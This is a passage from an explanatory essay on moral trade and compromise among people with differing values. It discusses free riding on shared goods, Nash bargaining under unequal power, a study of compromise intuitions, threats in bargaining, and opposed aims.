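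A person acting alone never pays for the shared good. But if everyone agrees to match each other's contributions, a dollar from each person adds $10 billion to it, which is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. Everyone should then stop paying for copies and cut spending on ordinary needs from $400 to $100. The last column of the table follows from these preferences.

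| What people do | Ordinary needs | Copies | Contribution to the shared good | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | $400 | $9,600 | 0 | 260 |
| Everyone contributes | $100 | 0 | $9,900 | 505 |
| One person refuses while the others contribute | $400 | $9,600 | 0 | 755 for the one who refuses |

The last row shows why this cooperation is hard. Everyone would rather have all contribute than none, but each person would do better still if only the others paid. Governments usually solve the problem with taxes, though a majority may then tax people for goods they don't want and leave a minority's shared goods unfunded. Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts would work better, but found free riding surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might even avoid paying by changing their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared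 good.

Free riding would be less of a problem for people who treat their own choices as evidence about what similar people will do. If many people elsewhere in a very large universe reason as Ben does, his decision to contribute or free-ride is evidence that they will do the same. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the decisions are linked.

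The gains also depend on how many people take part. With fewer than five billion people in the example, copies would still be the better purchase. The argument also doesn't work for people like Milo, who spend a fixed share of their money on moral goods whatever those goods cost. People won't always choose the most widely shared goal. Someone who values a benefit to their own nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone should prefer an agreement with one billion compatriots to one with ten billion people. A group might also pay for something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

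### People who want to expand and people who want less suffering

In the earlier example, Ben and Hana could reach a deal because he gained more from her stars than he lost by giving up programs that suffer. Shulman and Bostrom expect any policy that most people could accept to limit the creation of extremely bad lives, since humanity can flourish without them.

If Hana gives preventing suffering strict priority and Ben's projects can't avoid it entirely, safeguards are only a second best for her.

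### Power and fairness

A side gets more from a compromise if it is more likely to win a fight. In Tomasik's example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists, each side expects 50 points out of 100 without a deal if they are equally powerful. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they expect 80 points and the welfarists 20. Tomasik calculates that Nash's rule would then give them about 88 and 34, which is better for both than fighting. He accepts that such bargains reflect power and sees no way to avoid this.

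Someone outside the dispute might prefer a different rule, such as choosing the largest total benefit. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule people find more intuitive. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one case, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of benefits (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

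When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 answers matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. The product did well even when the chart displayed sums as areas. It also beat a sum with an inequality penalty of any size in cases where the two disagreed.

These results suggest that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. They don't show that people would accept Nash's rule when one side is much stronger, because the groups had equal power. The choice of rule hardly matters for Ana and Ben, because adding their scores also gives Ana about 0.7% of the resources. It matters more for Ben and Nina, because the sum of their scores is the same for every division, while the product is highest when they split the resources equally.

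### Threats

Some people bargain by threatening harm. In an example from Forethought, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob may think the world would have been better without her, whether or not he gives her the resources.

A threat changes the disagreement point. Suppose Ben and Pavel both have linear values and each own half of the galaxies. Pavel threatens to cause enough suffering to cancel all the good that Ben could do with his half, and he would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Ben would now get a value of 0 without a deal, instead of 0.5, so Nash's rule gives Pavel 75% of the galaxies. Ben loses half of his galaxies and gains nothing he didn't have before the threat.

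Satiable people can lose a lot of property to threats without losing much value. Ana would give up almost all of her galaxies to protect her planet. The larger danger is that someone refuses to give in and the other side carries out the threat. If carried-out threats used 1% of all resources, and the harm counted 100 times as much as the good those resources could have done, they would cancel all the good in the other 99%.

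Cooperation might even make threats more effective, because someone could threaten a whole group with one outcome that all its members hate. Forethought doubts that this would leave most groups worse off overall, but it could be bad for people like Hana, who care more about preventing harm than about the gains from cooperation. A law against threats might help, though Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. There is little public research on the problem, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

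### Concentrated power and broken promises

Trade gives people influence only if they have something to trade. If one person controls everything, Ana gets a planet only if that person cares about her at least a little. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that if power is concentrated, the people who shape the future will probably hold fewer value systems. In the example with ten billion people, a single ruler with the same preferences would spend $400 on ordinary needs, the remaining $100 trillion on copies, and nothing on the shared good.

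Spreading power out doesn't always help. Suppose each person wants nothing more for themselves after spending $400, and cares slightly about a shared good. A single ruler would then spend all but $400 of the $100 trillion on the shared good, while ten billion people would first spend $4 trillion on themselves. And if a majority decides everything, it can ban things it finds pointless but a minority values greatly, even when allowing them would take nothing from the majority.

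Another problem with deals across time or between possible worlds is that one side often has to pay after receiving its benefit. If there turn out to be a thousand galaxies, Ana gains nothing by sending Ben his $100,000. A court might force her to pay, but it is unclear whether existing law would recognise such a contract, and nobody can hold money in escrow before it exists.

No court can force great powers to keep their agreements. Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow at the same pace, so that neither becomes strong enough to take everything and each can retaliate against small violations by the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides remained vulnerable. But such a balance could fail if one side made a sudden technological advance.

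### Directly opposed aims

People with opposite aims can sometimes stop wasting resources opposing each other. Tomasik quotes Ord's 2008 suggestion for charities that campaign for and against gun control. If each side has $1 million and their campaigns would cancel out, they could give the $2 million to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries, without affecting gun laws. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that does this. Each side may believe that its own campaign is more effective, and donors may care more about showing loyalty than about changing the law.

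This solution requires a third cause that both sides value. If two people care only about whether a particular forest survives, and they want opposite outcomes, no trade can help both. But few people have values that narrow. Someone who hates the suffering of wild animals probably cares about it on every planet, while someone who loves wild nature may care mostly about Earth. The first could agree to leave Earth's forests alone if the second helped keep wildlife off a million other worlds.
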